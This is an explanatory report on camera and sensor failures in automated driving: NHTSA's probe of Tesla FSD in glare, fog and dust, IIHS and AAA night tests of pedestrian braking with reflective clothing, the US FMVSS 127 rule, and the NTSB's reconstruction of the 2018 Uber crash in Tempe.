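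The monitor itself adds delay. If it waits for two seconds of poor images, so that a bridge's shadow does not trigger it, the car travels another 60 metres before the alert. NHTSA wants to know how much time passes from when the obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages.

A car has to alert its driver before or as it enters thick dust, because an alert given when an obstacle appears would come too late. If the camera and the driver can both see only 60 metres ahead, a person comes into view two seconds before impact, as in the first row of the table. Even with that early alert, an attentive driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds can stop within 60 metres only from about 59 km/h or less. A car that brakes by itself after 0.4 seconds could stop in that distance from about 94 km/h, provided that its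 detector finds the person at the full 60 metres.

Slowing down is therefore a better response than an alert alone, because it shortens the stopping distance even if the driver does nothing. Handing over control at full speed may leave the driver in a situation nobody could manage. NHTSA has asked what FSD does at or before disengagement, including whether it brakes. According to 试驾备忘录, version 15 of FSD, released in November 2026, improved the car's speed control in bad weather, but the commentary gives no measurements.

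### Why a blinded camera can look like an empty road

If glare hides a vehicle ahead, the detector may return no box, just as it does when the road is empty. Planning software that receives only the boxes gets the same input in both cases and may keep the car at its current speed.

A short calculation shows how much less an absence of boxes means when the camera is impaired. Suppose there is a vehicle within 100 metres half of the time. In clear conditions the detector finds 99% of such vehicles, and in strong glare it finds 10%. If there is no box, the probability that a vehicle is nevertheless there is

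- in clear conditions, 0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5) ≈ 1%;
- in glare, 0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

This calculation assumes, for simplicity, that the detector never reports a vehicle that isn't there. In glare, the absence of a box barely changes the initial 50% probability that a vehicle is present. To tell the two situations apart, the software needs a measure of how well the detector is working, and the calibration results showed that the confidence scores cannot provide one.

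Tracking can sometimes reveal a problem with the view, such as when a vehicle that the software has followed for ten seconds vanishes without leaving the lane. But if the car was already in glare when it approached the vehicle, the software has no earlier track to lose. According to NHTSA, in some crashes FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A monitor that relied on vanished tracks could catch only the first kind of failure.

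### What NHTSA has found and what it alleges

NHTSA's firmest statement is that, in the crashes it has reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. The agency does not define "immediately" in seconds, but an alert within the last 2.5 seconds would have been useless to the driver in the timing example.

Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system did not detect the problem or gave the driver too little time to react. The statement about vehicles ahead refers to these crashes. Electrek applies it to all the crashes under investigation, but NHTSA's wording seems narrower, and the person killed in Arizona was a pedestrian.

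The agency is more tentative about the monitor in general, saying that the data "raise concerns" that the monitor fails in glare and airborne obscurants, both as Tesla first released it and after the update. The agency has not determined that the cars have a safety defect, and it still calls the defect "alleged" in its letter to Tesla. It also has not published a finding on what caused each crash.

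The best evidence about the update comes from Tesla, which analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update may have affected three of them if the cars had had it at the time. The update might not have prevented those three, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to use it. Tesla's statement also suggests that the company did not expect the update to change the other six. Nine crashes are too few to estimate reliably how often the update would help. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, which they probably are not, the 95% confidence interval for the share it might affect would run from about 7% to 70%.

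In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has changed its software since then. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* reproduces the release notes for FSD version 14.3.9, in which Tesla promises a better understanding of "rare and low-visibility scenarios". The notes give no detection distance or warning time, so they do not show whether the new version would have warned the drivers in time.

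It is also unclear how much the drivers contributed to the crashes. They were responsible for supervising the car, and some may have been able to see the danger. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that the conditions were impairing FSD, or that they had to intervene. It therefore asks Tesla to assess 15 public statements, including one that FSD can drive "in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that it "can operate in all conditions". The request is not a finding that the statements misled anyone, and Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision.

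If a company tells drivers that a system is not limited to specific conditions, drivers have little reason to expect it to reach a limit in fog. The engineers still need to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work, because without one they cannot decide when the monitor should warn the driver.

### Missing crashes and missing miles

The number of crashes is uncertain as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this "could have led to under-reporting" for parts of the period. A search for glare crashes won't find a crash video that nobody has labelled as showing glare. Engineers who rely on the same labels to collect training examples for the monitor would also miss some of the cases where it failed.

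NHTSA counts a crash as relevant if FSD was engaged at any point in the 15 seconds before it, which avoids missing crashes where the system disengages just before impact. At 108 km/h, a car covers 450 metres in that time. The count may also include crashes in which the driver had been in control for most of the 15 seconds, so FSD did not necessarily cause every crash on the list.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit of late reports, says that Tesla submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey alleges that a car may send Tesla no data if a crash is severe enough to destroy its communication equipment, so the company's figures may omit some of the worst crashes. That is plausible, but the letter does not establish how many crashes are missing.

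Outsiders have little chance of checking Tesla's incident data. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of the data on 22 reported incidents, and in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) it asked the same for eight incidents.

Calculating a crash rate for particular conditions requires the distance driven in those conditions as well as a complete list of crashes. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage with FSD and in other driving modes, but that request does not include a breakdown by weather. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard, states that the company's fleet-wide studies do not control for weather or lighting. If drivers mostly use FSD on clear days and drive themselves in fog, a simple comparison will make FSD look safer than it is.

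A fleet-wide average can also hide a large risk in rare conditions, much as the overall miss rate hid the miss rate for children. If 1% of the distance driven with FSD is in glare, fog or dust, and the crash rate there is ten times the rate elsewhere, the overall rate is only 9% higher than in good visibility. A difference that small would be easy to miss among the effects of new software, roads and drivers.

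### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), an openly critical article, quotes Musk's explanation from private messages to its author: "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". Musk argued that cameras alone would be safer than cameras combined with the ordinary radar of the time. Some Tesla engineers reportedly disagreed and warned that rain or sun could blind the cameras.

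Musk's argument can be correct if the software combines the sensors badly. Suppose a camera estimates a vehicle's sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 metres and a radar with an error of 1 metre, and the errors are independent. A simple average of the two has an error of √(0.2² + 1²) / 2 ≈ 0.51 metres, which is much worse than the camera alone. The best combination weights each sensor by one over its squared error. This gives the camera 96% of the weight and brings the error slightly below 0.2 metres, so adding the radar makes almost no difference in clear weather.

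Now suppose glare raises the camera's error to 2 metres. The combined error is 1.9 metres with the clear-weather weights and 0.9 metres with weights that fit the new conditions. A second sensor therefore helps little unless the software adjusts the weights when conditions change, so a car with radar still needs a degradation monitor.

In a call with investors in April 2025, Tesla described a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" that, according to NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The phrase appears to mean that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture.

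This could help. Suppose each pixel can register up to 10,000 units of light, and a low sun produces readings of 9,000 for the sky and 8,800 for a pale lorry in front of it. If ordinary processing turns everything above 8,000 into pure white, the lorry disappears from the picture, but the raw readings still differ by 200. Random variation in the number of photons is about √9,000 ≈ 95, so the difference is detectable, especially over many pixels. But if the glare is strong enough for both readings to reach 10,000, the difference is lost before the data reaches any software. A shorter exposure can prevent this, but it makes the shadowed parts of the image noisier.

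Raw readings help less in fog and dust, which scatter much of the light from a distant person before it reaches the lens. So even if the claim about glare is correct, it addresses only part of NHTSA's concern. The agency has asked for test results, a list of the cars and software versions that use the method, and an assessment of whether the method would have improved detection in each crash.

### What other sensors would add, and how they fail

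A second kind of sensor may still work when the cameras do not. Automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog barely weakens them. Sunlight does not dazzle the receiver, and radar also measures distance and relative speed directly.

Radar resolves fine detail poorly. The narrowest beam that an antenna of width D can form at wavelength λ is roughly λ/D radians wide. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres across at 50 metres. The radar may therefore fail to separate a person from a parked van beside them, particularly since people reflect radar much less strongly than metal does. Bridges and signs also return echoes, and the car may brake unnecessarily if the software mistakes one for an obstacle. Engineers can suppress echoes from stationary objects, but this may also hide a stopped car. High-resolution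 radar reduces the problem by combining many antennas. Musk conceded in the same messages that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars are now widely available.

Lidar gives much finer detail than radar and supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But its waves are only about a thousandth of a millimetre long, so fog scatters them much as it scatters visible light. The pulse also has to cross the fog twice. In the fog from the earlier example (β = 0.02 per metre), 37% of the direct light from a person 50 metres away reaches a camera, but only 14% of a lidar pulse survives the round trip. Dust can also return false echoes.

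Thermal cameras detect the heat that people give off, so they need no light and headlights do not dazzle them. They may see through thin haze better than ordinary cameras, but dense fog absorbs and scatters heat radiation too. On a hot afternoon, the road may be as warm as a person's clothes, which leaves little contrast. Ordinary glass also blocks the radiation, so the camera cannot sit behind the windscreen.

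A second sensor can help even if it is worse than the camera on most days. Suppose that in dust the camera misses 90% of vehicles and the radar misses 20%. If the car reacts when either sensor detects something, and their misses are independent, it misses 18%, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both sensors. Requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false alarms, but the car then misses 92%. A compromise is to slow down and alert the driver when the sensors disagree, instead of braking hard. This would also help with the blinded camera, because a radar echo from a place where the camera finds nothing is evidence that the road is not empty.

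Tesla may have the measurements needed to estimate how much radar would have helped in the nine crashes. NHTSA has asked how far away FSD's sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It has also asked for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after Tesla switched to cameras alone. Tests of the same kind of car in the same fog, with and without radar, would be far better evidence than a comparison between manufacturers, though the results would apply to the radar of 2021, not today's.

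NHTSA has also requested all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla supplied during the first inquiry. The agency says the document appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras in the nine crashes. Electrek infers that it almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. The title does suggest this, but it is not enough to tell whether the document contains road tests or one engineer's argument, or whether the radar in question would have detected a pedestrian.

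## Automatic braking and pedestrians in reflective clothing

Reflective clothing makes a pedestrian easier for drivers to see at night, but it can stop automatic emergency braking from working. In a track study published in January 2025, two of three cars did not slow at all for a mannequin with reflective strips on its limbs. On a lit road, both of those cars slowed for the same mannequin when it wore plain black clothing.

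### Three cars on a dark track

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the 2023 models of three small SUVs, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult-sized mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road.

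The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on its limbs and joints, or black clothing under a reflective running jacket. The strips and the jacket were retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so they look far brighter than white cloth to a driver sitting just behind the headlights. The researchers set the lighting at the crosswalk to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. They tested every outfit with low beams, and also tested black clothing on the unlit road with high beams.

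The researchers repeated each combination up to three times, stopping early if a car had clearly failed or succeeded twice in a row. Across 167 runs, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 runs, the Mazda in 88% of its 59, and the Subaru in one of its 53. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average percentage reduction in speed, so any figure below 100% means the car hit the mannequin at least once.

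| Car | Road lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| | 10 lux | 9 | 95 | 0 | 0 | – |
| | 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 | 68 |
| | 10 lux | 31 | 33 | 58 | 0 | – |
| | 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 | – |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
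| | 10 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | – |
| | 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |

A reduction of 84% leaves an impact at about 6 km/h, and one of 30% leaves 28 km/h.

Black clothing with and without the strips is the most informative comparison, because nothing else differs. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% and the Honda by 39% for plain black clothing, but neither slowed when the strips were added. The Honda never slowed for the jacket, while on the unlit road the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black.

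Each figure in the table comes from only about four to six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, so the Honda's drop from 95% to 62% when the lighting on white clothing increased may be due to chance. The result for the strips is much firmer, since the figure was zero for both cars at every level of lighting.

The Subaru had the best of the three systems, and its only collision also involved the strips. According to IIHS, the car slowed by more than 80% in that run, but this does not fit the study's averages. If the car stopped in time in 52 of 53 runs and its average speed reduction was 98%, it slowed by at most about 20% in the remaining run. The 82% in the table is probably an average over five runs, four with a reduction of 100% and one with about 10%, which would mean that the car barely slowed before the collision.

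### Road workers' clothing

Kidd and Spivey left open whether the strips would cause the same problem on road workers' bright clothing. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the motoring organisation AAA, partly answers this. AAA tested four other cars with a mannequin in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective material, an outfit that meets the US standard ANSI Class 3. The cars again travelled at 40 km/h, at night with low beams and no street lighting. When a car gave a warning, the test driver released the accelerator but did not brake. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

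| Car | Day, standard clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| All four, out of 20 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 |

In AAA's 2019 night-time tests, earlier versions of the same models neither warned the driver nor braked in any of 16 runs. The avoidance rate for pedestrians in standard clothing therefore rose from zero to 60%. *AAA*, a news summary in AASHTO Journal, concludes that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, but test-track results from four cars are not enough to establish that.

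With high-visibility clothing, the total at night rose from 12 to 13, but the Accord went from responding in three of five runs to responding in none. If clothing made no difference, three responses scattered at random over ten runs would all fall in the runs with standard clothing about one time in twelve, so AAA's result for the Accord is weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside the result for the CR-V, another Honda, which never slowed for the jacket or the strips. The Malibu's improvement from one response to three could easily be chance.

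A short delay in detection can decide whether a car hits someone. A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking as hard as the test cars did needs a little over 6 metres to stop. In one night run with the mannequin in standard clothing, the Accord began braking 8.9 metres away and stopped 1.1 metres short. In another run, it began braking at 5.9 metres and hit the mannequin at 17.5 km/h. At 40 km/h, the car covers the 3 metres between those braking points in 0.27 seconds, and a camera taking ten images a second records about three images in that time.

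The Model 3's daytime runs show that avoiding a collision is also an imperfect measure of detection. When the mannequin wore standard clothing, the car gave a warning every time but never applied its brakes. It avoided the mannequin three times, by 22 centimetres or less, only because its electric motor slowed it when the driver released the accelerator.

### What might defeat the detector

The track tests show that clothing affects whether some cars brake. They do not show why, because the researchers recorded the cars' speeds and warnings but not the output of their detectors. The tests count against only one explanation, a simple shortage of light, because at 20 lux the Honda and the Mazda slowed for plain black clothing but not for clothing with reflective strips.

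Kidd and Spivey conjecture that the strips break up the human outline. Black cloth almost disappears in low beams, so the camera may record only separate bright bars. The same bars help drivers because strips on the joints reveal the movement of walking, which people recognise quickly, an explanation that earlier experiments with people have tested. A detector that examines one image at a time cannot use this movement. However, a broken outline does not explain why, on the unlit road, the Mazda slowed more for the jacket, which lights up the upper body and leaves the legs dark, than for plain black.

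The brightness of the material could also be the cause. If a camera shortens its exposure because a jacket is very bright, the rest of the person appears darker. This is also conjecture, but it is consistent with AAA's daytime runs, in which the Accord stopped every time for the outfit it did not brake for at night. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put matt white tape in the same places as the strips. The pattern would be the more likely cause if the tape also prevented the cars from braking, and the brightness if it did not.

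A third conjecture is that the training data contained few night images of people in reflective clothing. Reflective material at night appears mostly on signs, traffic cones and trailers, so a network trained on such data might learn to treat it as background. The Accord's success by day suggests that the outfit was not entirely new to its detector, but night images of it may still have been rare. A carmaker could check this by counting such images in its training data. In the terms of the first section, this would be an outlier or a distribution shift rather than a changed concept, because the correct label is still "person".

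Radar did not solve the problem either. Two of the three cars in the first study had radar, including at least one of the two that failed. Thin strips should make little difference to a radar echo, so the radar may have detected the mannequin and the software may have ignored the echo because the camera did not confirm it. Requiring two sensors to agree has this drawback. Nobody has tested this explanation in these cars.

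Neither Kidd and Spivey's study nor the IIHS announcement includes a reply from the carmakers, and no retest of the same three models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The study used one adult mannequin, one speed and three cars, so it cannot show how common the problem is or how the cars would respond to a real person, whose walk and clothing vary more than a mannequin's.

### Crashes on real roads

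Earlier IIHS research, published in 2022, found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes of all severities by 27% but had a negligible effect on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey specify that there was no benefit at night without street lighting. The research covers older systems than the track tests, and these figures do not separate pedestrians by clothing.

The 27% reduction in crashes probably overstates the effect on deaths. NHTSA's rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) states that about half of pedestrian injuries but 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. Suppose the systems prevent no crashes in the dark, even on lit streets, which is too pessimistic. If half of all crashes happen in the dark, daytime crashes must fall by 54% to produce the overall 27% reduction. If daytime deaths fall by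 the same share, total deaths fall by only 0.23 × 54%, or about 12%.

People who wear reflective clothing for work affect the average even less. Vehicles struck and killed about 23 roadside assistance workers a year in the United States from 2020 to 2024, according to AASHTO Journal, compared with an estimated 7,314 pedestrians in 2023. A system that failed for every such worker at night could still have a good overall record, just as the detectors that often missed children could have a low overall miss rate.

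### What the official night tests include

IIHS has rated pedestrian braking at night since 2022. In its standard test, the adult and child mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. Before the clothing study, IIHS had given the Forester its highest night rating, "superior", and the CR-V "advanced", but had not rated the CX-5. Yet the CR-V did not slow at all for a mannequin in black on an unlit road with low beams. A good rating may therefore not hold in slightly different conditions, let alone with reflective clothing.

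The federal rule FMVSS 127 requires automatic pedestrian braking on all new cars and light trucks. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h). On the test track, a car must avoid touching the mannequin at all, by day and in the dark, which is a demanding standard. By June 2023, IIHS had tested 114 systems from the 2023 model year at night, and only 12 avoided the mannequin in every test.

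NHTSA also refused to let cars fail any runs when it repeats a test, although its consumer tests had required only five successes out of seven. Whether this is stricter depends on how many times the agency runs each test. A car that avoids the mannequin 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing one run, a 42% chance of passing at least five out of seven, and an 8% chance of passing five in a row.

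The rule's tests do not appear to include reflective clothing. The Code of Federal Regulations bases the test mannequins on an international standard for pedestrian targets, ISO 19206-2:2018, so that results are repeatable. In October 2025, more than a year after the rule was published, AAA was still urging regulators to add high-visibility clothing to their tests.

Testing with a fixed mannequin can also influence which sensors carmakers choose. The federal definition specifies the mannequin's appearance and how strongly it reflects radar, but not its temperature. A thermal camera is little help in detecting a mannequin as cool as the surrounding air. Teledyne FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* describes heated mannequins as a realistic alternative and reports that only a system with a thermal camera passed all the rule's night tests. Several ordinary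 2024 cars passed the daytime tests but not the night tests. Teledyne FLIR sells thermal cameras, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

### When carmakers design for the test

Suppose that one night-time pedestrian in a hundred wears reflective clothing, and that a braking system avoids 90% of collisions with other pedestrians but none with these. It avoids 89.1% of collisions overall. Making it work equally well for reflective clothing would raise that rate by 0.9 percentage points on the road, but would not change the result of a test in which every mannequin wears dark clothes. If engineers choose training images, thresholds and sensors to improve the test result, they design the car for the test's distribution. Weighting the test runs differently cannot correct the result, because none of them includes reflective clothing, just as the test set in the first section had no foggy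 images.

Some evidence suggests that carmakers design for tests. When they objected that none of the cars in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the proposed pedestrian requirements, the agency replied that these were "systems designed to meet a lower level of performance". It also cited its 2023 tests of six newer cars, at least one of which had met every requirement. ASC, a suppliers' group, opposed tests for unnecessary braking, arguing that a carmaker could program a car to pass any specific test. NHTSA kept two of them, driving over a steel plate and driving between two parked cars, but acknowledged that they set only a minimum.

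Carmakers also know the tests well, because they run many themselves. IIHS bases its ratings partly on data that carmakers submit. In its consumer ratings for model year 2026, NHTSA (2025) gives credit for new driver-assistance features if the manufacturer attests that a car passes.

Even so, nobody has shown that test protocols caused the failures with reflective clothing. Kidd and Spivey write only that the mannequin requirements "may encourage narrow design". The Forester, the Camry and the Model 3 faced the same kinds of test and did well at night with pedestrians in reflective clothing, so a fixed protocol does not prevent a carmaker from building a more robust system. Fixed protocols also help track progress, and AAA could measure the improvement since 2019 only because it repeated the same test.

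Kidd and Spivey recommend adding outfits to the standard tests, and AAA recommends adding high-visibility clothing. Testing every combination would be expensive. Four outfits, three levels of lighting and two crossing directions, with five runs of each combination, would take 120 runs per car. It would cost less to keep the standard outfit for comparison and add a few runs with other outfits. If these were drawn at random from a published list just before the test, carmakers would have to prepare for the whole list.

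### The US rule in late 2026

Carmakers must comply with FMVSS 127 by 1 September 2029, but that date may change. According to Harris and colleagues, NHTSA made minor amendments to the rule in November 2024, and the industry's main trade group challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In 2024 the agency had called the standard "very close to being within reach for many manufacturers", but its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed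 as much as expected". *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal's official publication, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that 20 manufacturers had fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The promise, made in 2016, covered low-speed braking to prevent rear-end collisions and did not require cars to detect pedestrians. NHTSA's proposal would clarify the permitted test speeds and add checks that a system warns the driver when it malfunctions. The agency announced no change to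 the test mannequins' clothing.

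## The Uber crash in Tempe with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. The software tracked her from then on, but it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

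### The last six seconds

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was driving itself along a mapped test route at about 72 km/h, in the right-hand of two through lanes. The operator, an employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The woman pushing the bicycle was walking from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The road was dry and had street lighting.

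The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted where each object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane or stationary | None |
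| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert, gradual slowdown planned |

The positions in the NTSB report imply that the pedestrian walked about 9 metres in this time, at a fairly steady 1.6 metres a second. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

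### Why a walking person appeared to stand still

The failure came between detection and braking. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of following the lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were already in the car's path.

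In an invented example, a person walks at 1.5 metres a second towards the path of a car that is four seconds away. The software measures the person's position once a second and needs two positions under the same label to calculate a speed. The label changes with each measurement, so the software never calculates one.

| Seconds until the car arrives | Label | Distance from the middle of the car's path | Predicted distance at arrival, history discarded | Predicted distance at arrival, history kept |
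|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vehicle | 6.0 m | 6.0 m | 6.0 m |
| 3 | Other | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | 0 m |
| 2 | Bicycle | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | Other | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |

Without the history, the software predicts at each measurement that the person will stay still, although the person has moved 1.5 metres since the previous one. It doesn't treat the person as an obstacle until they enter the car's path, which happens about 0.7 seconds before the car arrives if the car is 2 metres wide. If the software kept the history, it could predict the collision three seconds ahead from two measurements.

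In Tempe, the label sometimes lasted long enough for the software to use a little history, but the predictions were still wrong. A speed calculated from two positions a time Δt apart has a typical error of √2·σ/Δt, where σ is the error in each position. If σ is 10 centimetres, the speed error is 1.4 m/s for positions a tenth of a second apart, almost as much as the woman's walking speed, but only 0.14 m/s for positions a full second apart. With so little history, the assumed goal probably determined the prediction, and the software expected her to travel along the left lane like a vehicle.

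The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still predict their path from their measured speed, as long as it kept labelling them pedestrians. The Board says the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian partly because it made no provision for people crossing outside crosswalks, but does not explain how a rule about goals affected the label. Even a correct label would have helped little if it had not lasted, because the software would have discarded the record of her motion again with each change.

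### One second without braking

Uber's software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) of more than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the suppression began. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

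After that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make the crash less severe.

In a real emergency, a one-second delay makes a collision much harder to avoid. Stopping from speed v within a distance d requires a deceleration of v²/(2d). When the software detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the woman, so it needed to brake at about 8.5 m/s². Police measured the car's maximum average deceleration on that road at about 9 m/s², so it could only just have stopped in time, even if the brakes had acted instantly. A second later, the car was only about 3.5 metres from her, and stopping would have required about 47 m/s².

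Braking to make the crash less severe would have helped, but the limit on jerk mattered as much as the delay. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within its original limits, a rough calculation gives an impact speed of 56 km/h instead of 63. With a jerk of 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 38 km/h, and the car would have had little more than a third of the kinetic energy it had at 63 km/h.

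Predicting the woman's path earlier would have helped far more. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was just under 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding either limit.

Even mild braking might have prevented the collision if it had begun early. If the car had started to brake at 2 m/s² when it was 74 metres away, 3.9 seconds before the actual impact, it would have reached her path about a second later than it did, at 37 km/h. By then she would have walked another 1.6 metres, perhaps far enough to be out of its way. Gentle braking does little harm if the hazard is not real, so software can respond to an uncertain object without the violent manoeuvres that Uber feared.

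### How far this was an outlier

A person pushing a bicycle is hard to label for a classifier that must choose between pedestrians and bicyclists. If Uber's training data contained few such people, the pedestrian in Tempe may have been an outlier. This is only a possible explanation for the unstable labels, because the NTSB report does not give the number of such examples in the training data.

Such a crossing was uncommon but foreseeable on this road. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's training included motorised dummies that crossed this way. The city later counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in one day on about 150 metres of the road, though a nearby concert probably raised the numbers. Signs on the median directed people to use the crosswalk, but the median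 also had brick paving that looked like a path. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement and noted that more than 70% of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

Darkness does not explain the failure either. The lidar and radar, which work in the dark, had both detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash. Investigators at the site also found that people could see much better than in the car's video, where the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. In a police test four days after the crash, the driver spotted an officer in similar dark clothing from 194 metres.

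More training images of people with bicycles might have made the woman's label more stable, but they would not have changed the design rules. A person pushing a pram or a shopping trolley could have caused the same sequence of changing labels. The woman's successive positions alone showed that she was crossing the road, so the car did not need to identify her to avoid her.

### The operator and the company

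According to the Board, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction at the time.

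The Board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. Such an operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. This is strong evidence that the operator's distraction contributed to the crash, whatever the faults in the software.

The Board also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying close attention to a system that rarely fails. The operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera facing her but rarely reviewed the recordings, although checks over the previous year had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. The company had no safety division, and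 its head of operations also served as safety manager.

Uber had also removed safeguards that could have made up for a distracted operator. In autumn 2017, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two companies' radars could interfere and the brakes weren't able to prioritize conflicting commands.

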